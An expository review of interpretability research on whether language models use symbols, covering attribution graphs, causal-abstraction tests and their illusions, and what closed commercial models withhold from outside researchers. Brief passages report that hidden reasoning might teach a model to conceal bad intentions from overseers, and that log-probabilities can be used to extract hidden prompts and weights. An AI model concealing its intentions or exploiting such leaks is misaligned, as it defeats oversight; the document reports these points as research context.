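Outside researchers can apply the method to other models. Ameisen and colleagues published the training details and estimated that training a transcoder would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, for Google's Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,800 hours for the 9B version. An open-source program, described in PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, draws the graphs and runs the interventions on any model that already has trained transcoders. The interpretability company Goodfire reported its own attempt in *replicating circuit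 tracing for a simple mechanism*. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such features, has further replications by researchers from several organisations, though Anthropic was one of them.

Experiments on open models have also revealed a possible flaw in the tool. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a LessWrong post, describes a test on a small artificial network whose workings the experimenters knew. The transcoder reproduced the network's behaviour but represented a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. The penalty that keeps most features inactive favoured this misrepresentation. The post gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models, so a graph for Haiku might show fewer steps than the model takes. The interventions offer some protection, but they test whole groups of features rather than each arrow in the graph.

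Anthropic published interactive graphs, so anyone can question a label or a grouping, but readers have to trust the company for the activations behind them, the results of the interventions, and the choice of examples. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes that capture a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain how Haiku finds the two numbers to add, a step that would involve variable binding.

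A company that studies its own product chooses which model to examine and which results to publish, and it benefits from appearing to understand what it sells. There is no sign that this distorted the addition study. The researchers disclosed its weaknesses and reported an unflattering result, that the model misdescribes its own reasoning. The work on Llama, Pythia and GPT-J makes it more plausible that Haiku combines rough sizes with last digits, because independent teams found similar rules with different tools. That work can't confirm claims specific to Haiku, such as the change from 1995 to 1998. Unless Anthropic gives outsiders some form of access, only its own staff can repeat that experiment.

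## Whether an internal test can find symbols that are not there

Even a researcher with full access to a model can wrongly conclude that it uses symbols. An internal test has to translate between the symbols in a hypothesis and the numbers in a network. If the translation is complicated enough, it can introduce the symbols itself, and the researcher will attribute them to the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen with almost any network and any algorithm, and demonstrates it on language models that could not do the task being tested.

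### Matching an algorithm to a network

Many internal tests are based on the theory of causal abstraction, which describes an algorithm as a set of variables, each calculated from earlier ones. A network implements the algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching activations in the network.

One of Sutter and colleagues' examples comes from psychology. A learner sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both differ. An obvious algorithm uses two intermediate variables, P ("the first pair matches") and Q ("the second pair matches"), and answers yes if they are equal. For cup–cup and key–pen, P is true and Q is false, so the answer is no. For an input that starts with hat–shoe, P is false. Copying this value of P into the first calculation makes both variables false,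 so the answer becomes yes.

To test whether a network has P, a researcher takes the activations that supposedly hold P from the hat–shoe run, patches them into another run, and checks whether the network's answer also becomes yes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such patches that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

Networks rarely store a variable in dedicated neurons, so the researcher also needs an alignment map. This is a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, some of which stand for P. The researcher converts the activations from both runs, replaces one run's numbers for P with the other's, converts the result back and lets the network finish. Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds the map by training. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the map so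 that the network's answers after these replacements match the algorithm's as often as possible. The original method allowed only rotations, a simple kind of linear map in which each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones.

### A map that does the work

Sutter and colleagues' theorem concerns what happens without that restriction. If the map can be any reversible function, then every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

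- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as all texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network does the task correctly.

None of these conditions concerns how the network reaches its answers, so the test can find symbols that are not there. Suppose a network has memorised the answer to every pair of pairs, and one of its layers holds only two numbers, an arbitrary serial number for the input and the answer (1 for yes, −1 for no). Later layers use only the answer, and nothing in the network corresponds to P or Q.

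An alignment map can still use the serial number to look up P and Q for that input. When the researcher changes P, the map must convert the new values back into activations. It can compare the new P with Q, write 1 if they are equal, and add a serial number that no real input uses. If they are equal, the network then answers yes, as the algorithm predicts, but the map made the comparison and the network only read out the result.

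A network that gets the task wrong can pass in the same way. Without a swap, the map converts the activations and its inverse restores them unchanged, so the network still gives the wrong answer. After a swap, the map can make the network give the right one.

### Models that could not do the task

Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, with prompts like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which calls for "Juana". The algorithm had one variable, recording whether the giver was the first or the second person named. The models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 million and 70 million did not.

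The flexible maps were small reversible neural networks. With these maps, the algorithm matched untrained, randomly weighted models of all four sizes with 100% accuracy. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results at every checkpoint, including those before that step. Rotations came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

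With the pairs of objects, flexible maps reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks, where guessing would give about 50%. In trained networks, P and Q had been easy to find with rotations in the early layers and hard to find in the third. With flexible maps, they could be found almost perfectly in every layer, so the difference between layers disappeared.

In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew the right answer because they had trained networks to use a particular algorithm. Each network received three pairs of objects. Let A, B and C mean that the first, second and third pair match. Then "(A and B) or (B and C)" always gives the same answer as "B and (A or C)", but the intermediate variables differ. These are the approximate accuracies when the researchers looked for each algorithm in the second layer:

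| Algorithm the network learned | Algorithm tested | Rotation | Flexible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | The same | 100% | 100% |
| (A and B) or (B and C) | B and (A or C) | 75% | Nearly 100% |
| B and (A or C) | The same | 100% | 100% |
| B and (A or C) | (A and B) or (B and C) | 65% | 100% |

The test identified the right algorithm with rotations but not with flexible maps. Allowing only simple maps could avoid this error, but the test would then miss any variable that a network stores in a more complicated way. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

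How serious the dilemma is for language models depends partly on how often they store variables non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes do, including the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for numbers and a circle for days of the week. Geiger and two co-authors describe findings like the circle as linear but multi-dimensional, and wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a truly non-linear variable in a large pretrained model.

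The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. One algorithm for the pairs of objects stored the first object, and flexible maps never got far above 50% accuracy on it with new inputs. A map trained on 1,000 examples could reach 99% on those examples by memorising them, but one trained on 1.28 million stayed at or below 55% even on its training examples.

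The Pythia result also changed when Sutter and colleagues tested the flexible map on names that were not in its training data. The map failed on the untrained model with 410 million parameters but still worked perfectly on the trained one. The map's earlier success on random weights apparently depended on memorising names.

### Illusions with simple maps

A test can still mislead when the maps are restricted. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes an illusion that arises when researchers patch only a subspace, meaning certain weighted sums of the activations. Suppose a layer holds two numbers. The first is 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, but later layers do not use it. The second is always 0, though later layers would respond if it changed. Patching either number alone therefore has no effect.

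A researcher could instead patch the sum of the two numbers and leave their difference unchanged. The singular prompt has the numbers 1 and 0, so its sum and difference are both 1. The plural prompt has the sum −1. The patched numbers must add up to −1 and differ by 1, which makes them 0 and −1. The second number is now nonzero for the first time, and the model switches to a plural verb. The patch has this effect because it connects an unused record of the subject to a dormant pathway, though it seems to have found the variable the model uses. Makelov and colleagues concluded that subspace patching needs additional evidence, not that it is useless.

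*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objected that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. For example, a network may write a variable partly into numbers that later layers ignore, and a patch that includes those numbers need not be misleading. Wu and colleagues attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues observed in practice to how the patches were trained and evaluated.

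The dispute resumed in November 2026, when Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can join two directions that a model uses for unrelated purposes. They invented a rule that no competent model of English follows, in which a male subject takes "is" and a female subject takes "are". Pythia-1b tracks a subject's gender and also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A map could connect the two, so that swapping the supposed variable between "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter" changed the verb. This map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, since it could also stretch and mix two of the rotated numbers. The researchers proved that rotations can produce the same effect under stricter conditions.

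The same thing can happen with a hypothesis far more plausible than the rule about gender. The last digits produce a carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29. If a model stores the carry as a variable, copying it from the second sum to the first should change 91 to 81. Rotations found no such variable in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets more than 99% of two-digit sums right, but the slightly more flexible map found one that passed the test.

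Llama does not seem to use a carry variable. Removing the two dimensions that a linear map had found for the carry lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, a slightly larger drop than removing random dimensions caused. A map could also use the presence of a carry to change answers by amounts other than 10, which is unrelated to carrying. These results fit the evidence that language models add by combining rough sizes with last digits, but they do not prove that Llama has no carry variable, because a model can compensate for a missing part, and a real carry might be stored in a form that linear maps can't detect.

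### Implementing an algorithm and explaining behaviour

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the 2025 theorem but disagree about its importance. They compare it to an old problem raised by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that ordinary physical objects implement almost any computation if any mapping is allowed. Many philosophers responded by requiring the mapping to respect causes and effects, but the theorem shows that this requirement is not enough.

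Geiger and colleagues distinguish between implementing an algorithm and explaining behaviour. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even when the map between them is contrived, because the map still gives a researcher real control over the network's answers. But such a map may explain very little, since a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in untested situations.

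They illustrate this with two circuits for judging pairs. One calculates P and Q and then compares them. The other calculates P and the final answer, but never Q. A map can still recover Q from the second circuit, because Q is true exactly when P and the answer are both true or both false. Both circuits therefore implement the algorithm under the permissive definition, although the second has no separate part for Q. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions does not establish where a network represents each variable.

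Whether the child really computes Q matters when the task changes. Suppose a child who can judge a pair of shapes against a pair of faces is shown arrows instead of faces. If the child judges each pair separately, it only has to notice whether the arrows match, and the rest of the method works as before. If Q exists only in the researcher's map, there is no reason to expect the method to carry over. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would do on altered tasks, such as judging whether a price lies in a given range when the currency is unfamiliar.

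This is a reasonable defence of distributed alignment search, which Geiger helped to develop, but it is also a significant concession. On this view, a high score after swaps does not by itself show that a model reasons with symbols in any interesting sense. The evidence has to come from how well the supposed symbols carry over to new cases.

### Safeguards

Some of the experiments in earlier sections are more vulnerable to these problems than others. Yang and colleagues copied whole head outputs from one run to another, without a trained map that could itself produce the result. DISCOVER fits a formula to the network's activations rather than to the right answers. Distributed alignment search is more vulnerable because it trains its map to produce the result that counts as success.

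Several precautions reduce the risk:

- **Use the simplest map that works.** A rotation can do less of the task itself than a neural network can. But the false carry in Llama came from a linear map, so simplicity is not sufficient.
- **Run the same test where the answer is known.** A map that finds an algorithm in a network with random weights, or finds the wrong one in a network trained to use another, is too powerful. Random weights may not expose false variables like the carry, which depend on directions that a model acquires in training. For these, a better control is an absurd rule such as the one about gender and verbs.
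- **Keep some names or combinations out of the map's training.** This exposed the memorised names in Pythia, and DISCOVER uses it to rule out a lookup table. It would probably not expose the gender rule, because a model's record of gender also covers nouns that the map has not seen.
- **Remove the supposed variable.** If the model does just as well without it, the model probably wasn't using it, unless another part has taken over.
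- **Predict new behaviour.** A researcher who claims to have found a variable should be able to say in advance which unfamiliar problems the model will solve and which mistakes it will make.

Most of these precautions require at least as much access as the original test. Training a map, withholding items from it and removing a variable all require the model's activations, and building an untrained copy requires knowing its exact architecture. Outsiders can check a prediction about new behaviour in a closed model with prompts alone, but someone with access to the model's internals has to make the prediction first.

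## What a closed model withholds from each test

Outsiders can't run most of these checks on a commercial model because they can only send it text and read the reply. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) works out what researchers can still validly conclude under those conditions. It defines a closed model as a system that takes in text through an interface, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. That procedure may include several language models and other software. With an open-weight model, researchers can run the network by itself.

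Michaelov and colleagues describe three problems with closed models. The first is versioning: a model can change or disappear while people are still studying it. The second is credit assignment: it is hard to separate what the network contributed to an answer from what the rest of the system did. The third is information restriction: the system returns too little of what the network computed.

### Models that change or disappear

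Michaelov and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to judge whether numbers were prime. Scores changed by as much as 60% when OpenAI replaced the March 2023 versions with the June versions. Nobody can now repeat the GPT-3.5 half of the test, because both versions of that model are gone.

Tests for symbolic reasoning rely on unfamiliar problems, so they are especially vulnerable once those problems are published. After Lewis and Mitchell published their puzzles with shuffled alphabets, any developer could train on them. If a closed model fails such puzzles in March and a version with the same name passes them in December, an outsider can't tell whether it has learned a general rule or just the puzzles. With an open-weight model, a researcher could at least keep the March version and compare it with the December one on new puzzles.

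Some companies offer dated versions of their models, but only for a limited time. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down the November 2025 version of GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027, and Google lists retirement dates in 2027 for several Gemini models. Other names are designed to refer to different models over time. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), "chat-latest" refers to the newest model in ChatGPT, which the company regularly replaces.

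A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, kept both names, and advised people who used images to rerun their evaluations. The fix probably didn't affect text-only tests, but a tester who hadn't read the announcement would not have known about it.

A company could largely solve the problem by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable time and guaranteeing that they won't change. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no company that did all three. Until one does, they recommend that researchers report the version and date of each test, which at least lets readers know when not to expect the same result.

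### One multiplication with four explanations

Suppose someone asks a chat product for 48,271 × 90,653 and gets the right answer, 4,375,910,963. The school method takes 25 single-digit products and a long series of carries, so it is tempting to conclude that the network has learned the method. But the product could have reached the answer in several ways:

| How the product got the answer | Where it kept the digits and carries | What the network had to do |
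|---|---|---|
| It called a calculator | In the calculator | Copy two numbers into the right places |
| It wrote and ran a program | In the computer's memory | Choose the operation and write the code |
| It reasoned in hidden text | In text the user never sees | Do each small step and find the right digits in the text |
| It answered directly | In the network's activations | Do the whole multiplication |

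The answer is evidence about how the network's activations handle a whole multiplication only if the last explanation is true. Under the first two, the symbolic engine is ordinary software outside the network. Michaelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a system that could call a calculator did better at arithmetic than the language model inside it.

Marcus has long argued for hybrids, because neural networks are good at learning and symbolic systems are good at generalising. The symbolic machinery he considers essential includes equations and computer code, in which a programmer can state variables and operations explicitly. A model that multiplies by writing and running a program is therefore a hybrid, and Marcus argues that OpenAI and xAI accidentally vindicated him in 2025 by building such systems.

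This is a fair description of the products. A company can't cite answers that came from a calculator as evidence that pure neural networks succeed. But the hybrid design doesn't show that the network lacks symbols of its own. Accountants who know long multiplication use spreadsheets because spreadsheets are faster and make fewer mistakes, and a company might add a calculator to a model for the same reasons. A right answer from a hybrid product therefore can't show whether the network itself has symbols.

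Outsiders can narrow down the explanations by using the company's programming interface (API) instead of its chat product, because the developer usually chooses the tools in the API. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), for example, list code execution and web search among the capabilities of Gemini 4 Neon. A developer who enables neither should get an answer from the model alone, but has to trust that the company used nothing else.

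Another way to check for a hidden calculator is to make the numbers longer. A calculator that handles 40-digit numbers is as accurate with them as with five-digit ones, while a network working alone tends to make more mistakes as the steps add up. If accuracy falls steadily with length, the system probably didn't use a calculator. If accuracy stays perfect, the system may have used a tool or reasoned very carefully in hidden text.

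Most chat products also add a hidden system prompt, written by the company, before the user's message. Models are sensitive to small changes in wording, so an instruction to check all arithmetic might raise the score even if the network is the same. According to Michaelov and colleagues, Claude is one of the few products whose company publishes any of this text.

How the system chooses tokens is usually hidden too, although outsiders can sometimes work it out. The lecture slides *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models* (Finlayson, 2026) give the example of repeatedly asking a model for a random letter. If only five different letters ever come back, the system is probably choosing among the five most likely tokens.

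Users may not know which network they are testing. Finlayson recounts that in September 2024 a developer announced Reflection 70B, calling it the best open model in the world. Within days, a user alleged that the public interface was passing questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and deleting the word "claude" from the replies.

### Answers without probabilities

Even if the tester knew that the network had worked alone, the text would show only its final answer. In base 9, 25 + 37 is 63, and a model that falls back on base 10 writes 62. Suppose two models both answer 63, but one gives 62 almost no probability and the other gives it 45%. They probably differ in how well they have separated the rule for carrying from memorised sums. The tester could detect this difference by comparing the log-probabilities of the two answers, but not by comparing the texts.

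A model's stated confidence is not a reliable substitute for its output probabilities, because the model has no direct access to them and the figure it writes need not match them. Asking it to choose between two answers changes the task. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who forgets her pillow and stuffs an old sweater with something instead. A model with some physical common sense should assign "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if neither is its first choice. Asking the model which word makes more sense also tests its ability to answer questions about language, which favours larger and more heavily tuned models.

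A tester could instead repeat the prompt and count how often each answer appears. This works for common mistakes but is inefficient for rare ones, since an answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has only a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 tries. The frequencies also depend on the system's sampling settings. OpenAI doesn't let users change these for GPT-6 Astra, and Google tells developers to remove them from requests to Gemini 4.

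### What the main companies provide at the end of 2026

None of the three largest American providers offers log-probabilities for its leading models, as far as their documentation shows. The other entries in this table also come mostly from the companies' guides for developers:

| | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | No | No | Not among the listed features |
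| Reasoning text | Summary on request | Summary on request | Summary on request |
| Can users turn reasoning off? | No | No | No, the lowest setting is "low" |

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, June 2026) reported that the Claude and GPT-5 families gave users no log-probabilities. But developers on OpenAI's developer forum reported getting them from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 with reasoning turned off, though asking for more than one candidate per token caused server errors in some of these models (*GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*).

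For the newer models, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log-probabilities from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always use reasoning. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without it, so outsiders may still be able to get log-probabilities from them.

Google has also restricted access to log-probabilities. Its *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* introduced them for Gemini on Google's cloud platform and announced that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users reported that the feature had stopped working overnight, although the models' names hadn't changed. When J_Kvt asked on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, whether this was a bug, the reply was that the Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities. Google's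 launch notes for Gemini 4 Neon describe its features in detail but don't mention log-probabilities.

Where companies do provide log-probabilities, they usually cover only the few most likely tokens. If a token such as 62 isn't on the list, the tester learns only that it was less likely than the last token listed. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now withdrawn, that gives the probability of whichever token the user chooses.

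Reasoning text is also less informative than it looks. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* explains that no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. Users can request a summary, but a different model writes it, and newer models return an empty reasoning field by default. In one of the guide's sample replies, the empty field is followed by "The answer is 12,231," which is 27 × 453. A tester who received this reply couldn't tell how the model had found the answer.

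OpenAI and Google appear to have similar arrangements. In *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, another discussion on OpenAI's forum, a developer concludes from the documentation that reasoning models provide summaries instead of the raw text. According to Google's *Gemini が考えています*, a Japanese-language guide with Gemini 3 examples, the default reply contains only the final answer, but developers can request summaries.

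A summary of a model's reasoning may leave out the steps that a test for symbolic reasoning needs. To check whether a model carried the 1 correctly in every column, a reader needs to see every column, but a summary might report only that the model used long multiplication. The model that wrote the summary could also have corrected an error or introduced one.

The length of a model's hidden reasoning is easier to recover than its content. Anthropic charges for every token of hidden reasoning, so subtracting the visible tokens from the billed output tokens shows roughly how long the reasoning was. Shojaee and colleagues found that models reasoned at less length as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle became too hard for them. Outsiders could still check that on a recent Claude model, but they couldn't read the moves the model had considered.

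Tests that forbid written reasoning have also become harder to run. The models in *Think Fast* could answer without reasoning first, but Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 reject a request to turn reasoning off. Both sometimes skip reasoning on simple problems, and a tester could keep only those replies, which have no reasoning field. But the sample would then depend on when the model skips reasoning, and would probably leave out the hard problems that matter most. Some smaller models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, still allow reasoning to be turned off.

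### Which tests outsiders can still run

The table lists the main experiments described so far. A "yes" means outsiders can run the experiment, although the result may be hard to interpret.

| Experiment | What it requires | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change names, numbers or conventions (kiwis, base 9, nonsense words) | Text | Yes, but it tests the whole system | Yes |
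| Make a problem longer (Tower of Hanoi) | Text and control over tools | Yes, if the tool settings are reliable | Yes |
| Forbid written reasoning | Control over reasoning | Some models only | Yes |
| Measure how close another answer came | Log-probabilities of chosen tokens | Rarely | Yes |
| Reverse familiar pairings (cheese eats mouse) | Text, plus training data for less obvious pairs | Obvious pairs only | Obvious pairs only |
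| Patch attention heads or exchange binding IDs | Reading and changing activations | No | Yes |
| Replace activations with a formula (DISCOVER) | Reading and changing activations on thousands of inputs | No | Yes |
| Draw attribution graphs and suppress features | Weights and activations | No | Yes |
| Train a map between an algorithm and a network | Activations and the ability to train through the network | No | Yes |
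| Watch a mechanism form during training | Saved checkpoints | No | Only if the developer releases them |
| Compare mechanisms under different training data | Control over training | No | No |

A company's own staff can run all of these tests on its models, as Anthropic's did when they traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outsiders cannot run any experiment that edits a closed model's internal states, and these experiments provide the best evidence for or against symbols.

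Michaelov and colleagues similarly consider closed models unsuitable for research in general on internal mechanisms. They think outsiders could in principle infer something about how a closed model works from its behaviour, but only after dealing with all three problems. The behavioural tests in the table are therefore weaker than they look when applied to a commercial product. If GPT-6 Astra does equally well on a logic problem in English and in nonsense words, it might follow rules that ignore content, or it might have translated both versions into formulas in its hidden text and run a program on them.

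### What a closed model can still prove

A single success refutes the claim that no system of a certain type can do something, even if the model later changes. Michaelov and colleagues call this an existence proof and consider closed models suitable for it. They also accept closed models as a source of solutions that people can check independently, such as a mathematical proof, which a mathematician can verify without knowing what wrote it.

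It is hard to decide which claim a success refutes. If a system with a code interpreter proves a theorem, that success refutes the claim that systems built around language models can't prove such theorems. It refutes the same claim about a network working alone only if someone shows that the interpreter contributed nothing essential.

Knowing that a model can do a task can also help researchers decide where to look for the mechanism. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could answer Bogdan and Lindsey's questions about who prepares food and who consumes it, so at least two systems can link two people to one word in different roles. But both are closed, so outsiders can't find out whether they use a better form of binding or just write the relationships down in their hidden reasoning.

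Cases like this support the main objection to avoiding closed models, which is that the most interesting abilities may appear in them first. Michaelov and colleagues reply that a company's claim to lead on a task needs evidence that the comparison was stable and fair. This is a good answer when the lead is a few points on a benchmark, but it is less convincing when a closed model does something that people can verify and that no open model has done.

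Closed models are the right subject for some other questions. A study of how chatbots affect the public should examine the chatbots the public uses, including their hidden components. A bank that wants to know whether a product calculates interest correctly may not care whether the network or a calculator does the arithmetic.

### Why companies keep models closed

Finlayson lists four motives for keeping models closed: money, liability, security and safety. The liability example is the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI. The security example is that someone with a model's weights can use them to design inputs that make it misbehave.

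Log-probabilities can also reveal information that a company wants to keep secret. Two research teams, one of them Finlayson's, used the scores that models return to recover the weights of the models' final layer. Other researchers, and later Finlayson, trained programs to reconstruct a hidden prompt from a model's log-probabilities. A company that wants to protect its system prompt therefore has a reason to withhold log-probabilities, even though they would help a tester compare 62 with 63.

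*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) describes two reasons OpenAI had for hiding its models' reasoning. First, the company wanted to read the unfiltered reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If users could see that text, the company would feel pressure to train the model to keep it clean, and the model might learn to hide its intentions instead. Second, a competitor can train a cheaper model on the reasoning of a better one. The Chinese company DeepSeek instead showed everyone the full reasoning of its R1 model. OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of training R1 on output from OpenAI's models.

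The same article, from June 2025, praised Anthropic for showing Claude's reasoning in full, though by then only some models did so. *Extended thinking*, a guide from Amazon's cloud service, AWS, says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but customers had to contact their account team to get the same from Claude 4 models. Anthropic now says it provides only summaries in order to prevent misuse. It also warns that recent models may refuse requests to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer.

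These are serious reasons for withholding weights and raw reasoning, and fairly good ones for withholding log-probabilities. They are much weaker reasons for withholding old versions and records of tool use. Keeping an old model running costs money but reveals little that users couldn't have learned while it was current. A record of whether a chat product used a calculator would be of almost no use to a rival, and it would rule out one of the four explanations for the multiplication. A company with good reason not to publish something could still share it with selected researchers under agreed conditions.

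### What open weights leave out

An open-weight model would make the multiplication much easier to study. A researcher could run OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b without tools, read its reasoning or prevent it from writing any, and record the probability of every digit. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes the raw reasoning as meant for analysis and safety research, though it advises developers not to show it to the public. The researcher could also save a copy of the weights so nobody could change or withdraw the model.

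Cost is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Michaelov and colleagues point to the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a similar service in Europe, which give researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open models.

The most important information still missing is usually the training data. We can't tell from GPT-OSS-20b's weights whether the model has seen a particular sum in base 9, or whether it has seen a certain noun only as the subject of a sentence. Researchers have tried to infer a model's training texts from its behaviour, but Finlayson points out that a well-trained model gives high probability to all plausible text, including text it has never seen, and doesn't memorise everything it has seen.

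A few developers release much more. Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, which come with their training data, training code and checkpoints. A researcher can search the data for a test item and compare checkpoints to see when a mechanism appears. Pythia also has versions trained from different random starting points, which help show whether a mechanism arose by chance in one training run.

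Even then, a researcher can only observe the effects of the data the developer chose. Li and Webb compared networks trained with and without role-token bias. To repeat that comparison on a model the size of OLMo, someone would have to train the model again.

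## Using an open model as a stand-in for a closed one

Researchers without access to GPT-4o's internals can study those of Llama or Qwen and assume that GPT-4o works the same way. Apart from companies' studies of their own products, nearly all the internal experiments described so far used open models, so applying their results to commercial models depends on this assumption. Similar answers alone don't justify it, because Li and Webb trained equally accurate networks that used different mechanisms. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, a study from Meta, Chlenski and colleagues measured how well open models stand in for closed ones, using tests that need only log-probabilities from the closed model. They published a revised version with more cautious conclusions in November 2026.

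### What two log-probabilities reveal

A transformer calculates each token's logit by taking the dot product of its final internal state (the residual stream after the last layer, rescaled) and a fixed vector for that token. Suppose the final state is [2, 1], the vector for "true" is [3, 1] and the vector for "false" is [1, 2]. The logit for "true" is then 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, and the logit for "false" is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4.

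An interface that returns log-probabilities shows each logit minus the same constant. If that constant is 7.2, the user sees −0.2 for "true" and −3.2 for "false". The user can't work out the 7.2 but doesn't need it, because it cancels:

log p(true) − log p(false) = −0.2 − (−3.2) = 3 = 7 − 4.

This difference, called the log-odds, is positive when the model favours "true" and negative when it favours "false". Subtracting the two token vectors first gives [2, −1], and multiplying the final state by that vector also gives 4 − 1 = 3. The log-odds therefore measures the final state along one direction, although the user can see neither the state nor the direction.

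The log-odds measure the final state along only one direction, which leaves most of it unknown. A final state of [1, −1] would give the same log-odds of 3, and real final states contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. In the open models, the vectors for "true" and "false" also point in fairly similar directions, so the difference between them captures only a small part of the final state.

### Comparing answers and reasons

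To find out what an answer depends on, Chlenski and colleagues used leave-one-out ablation. They deleted one sentence from the prompt, ran the model again and recorded how much the log-odds changed. If the log-odds is 3 with the whole prompt and 0.5 without the second sentence, that sentence contributed 2.5 towards "true". This contribution is called the sentence's attribution. They then compared pairs of models in three ways:

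| Measure | What it compares | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction fidelity | The log-odds for each prompt | Log-probabilities |
| Attribution fidelity | The change in log-odds when each sentence is deleted | Log-probabilities |
| Mechanistic fidelity | Internal measurements, such as how much attention each sentence receives | Both models' internal states |

For questions with two possible answers, each measure is a squared correlation. It is 0 if the two models' values are unrelated and 1 if one model's values are an exact linear function of the other's.

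The study covered eleven models from four families. The researchers ran five of them on their own hardware (four sizes of Qwen2.5, and Llama-3.1-8B) and used the other six through APIs. They treated all six as closed, but only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite were, since the other three were larger Llama models whose weights anyone can download. The four benchmarks were BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage), ANLI (whether one statement follows from another), WinoGrande (filling in a blank) and RACE (multiple-choice reading comprehension).

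On BoolQ, the median prediction fidelity over all 55 pairs of models was 0.718, and the median attribution fidelity was 0.451. For the 30 pairs of an open model and a "closed" one, the medians were 0.669 and 0.404. Models agreed more closely on the answers than on which sentences led to those answers, and the same was mostly true on the other benchmarks.

Running the same closed model twice gives slightly different results, but this noise doesn't explain why attribution fidelity was only 0.451, since even the noisiest pair could have reached 0.913. Two models can also seem to agree without responding to what a sentence says. To measure this, the researchers shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same place in the prompt and the same answers from both models. Attribution fidelity was still 0.175, nearly all of it from deleting the question, which affects every model in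 a similar way. When they counted only sentences from the passage, shuffling lowered attribution fidelity from 0.404 to 0.017. This suggests that the models do share some of their reasons, but far from all of them. They shared fewer when the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, and the median fell to 0.168.

### How the correct answer affects the gap

The comparison between 0.718 and 0.451 is not straightforward, because two models can have a high squared correlation just from answering correctly. Suppose two models answer four questions correctly. On the two whose answer is "true", the first model's log-odds are 8 and 10 and the second's are 10 and 8. On the two whose answer is "false", the first model's are −8 and −10 and the second's are −10 and −8. The models disagree about which question in each pair is clearer, but their squared correlation over all four is 0.95 because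 both put the true statements far above the false ones.

Attributions don't get this boost, since each is a difference between two versions of the same prompt. Chlenski and colleagues therefore recalculated both measures on prompts with the same correct answer:

| BoolQ prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
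| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
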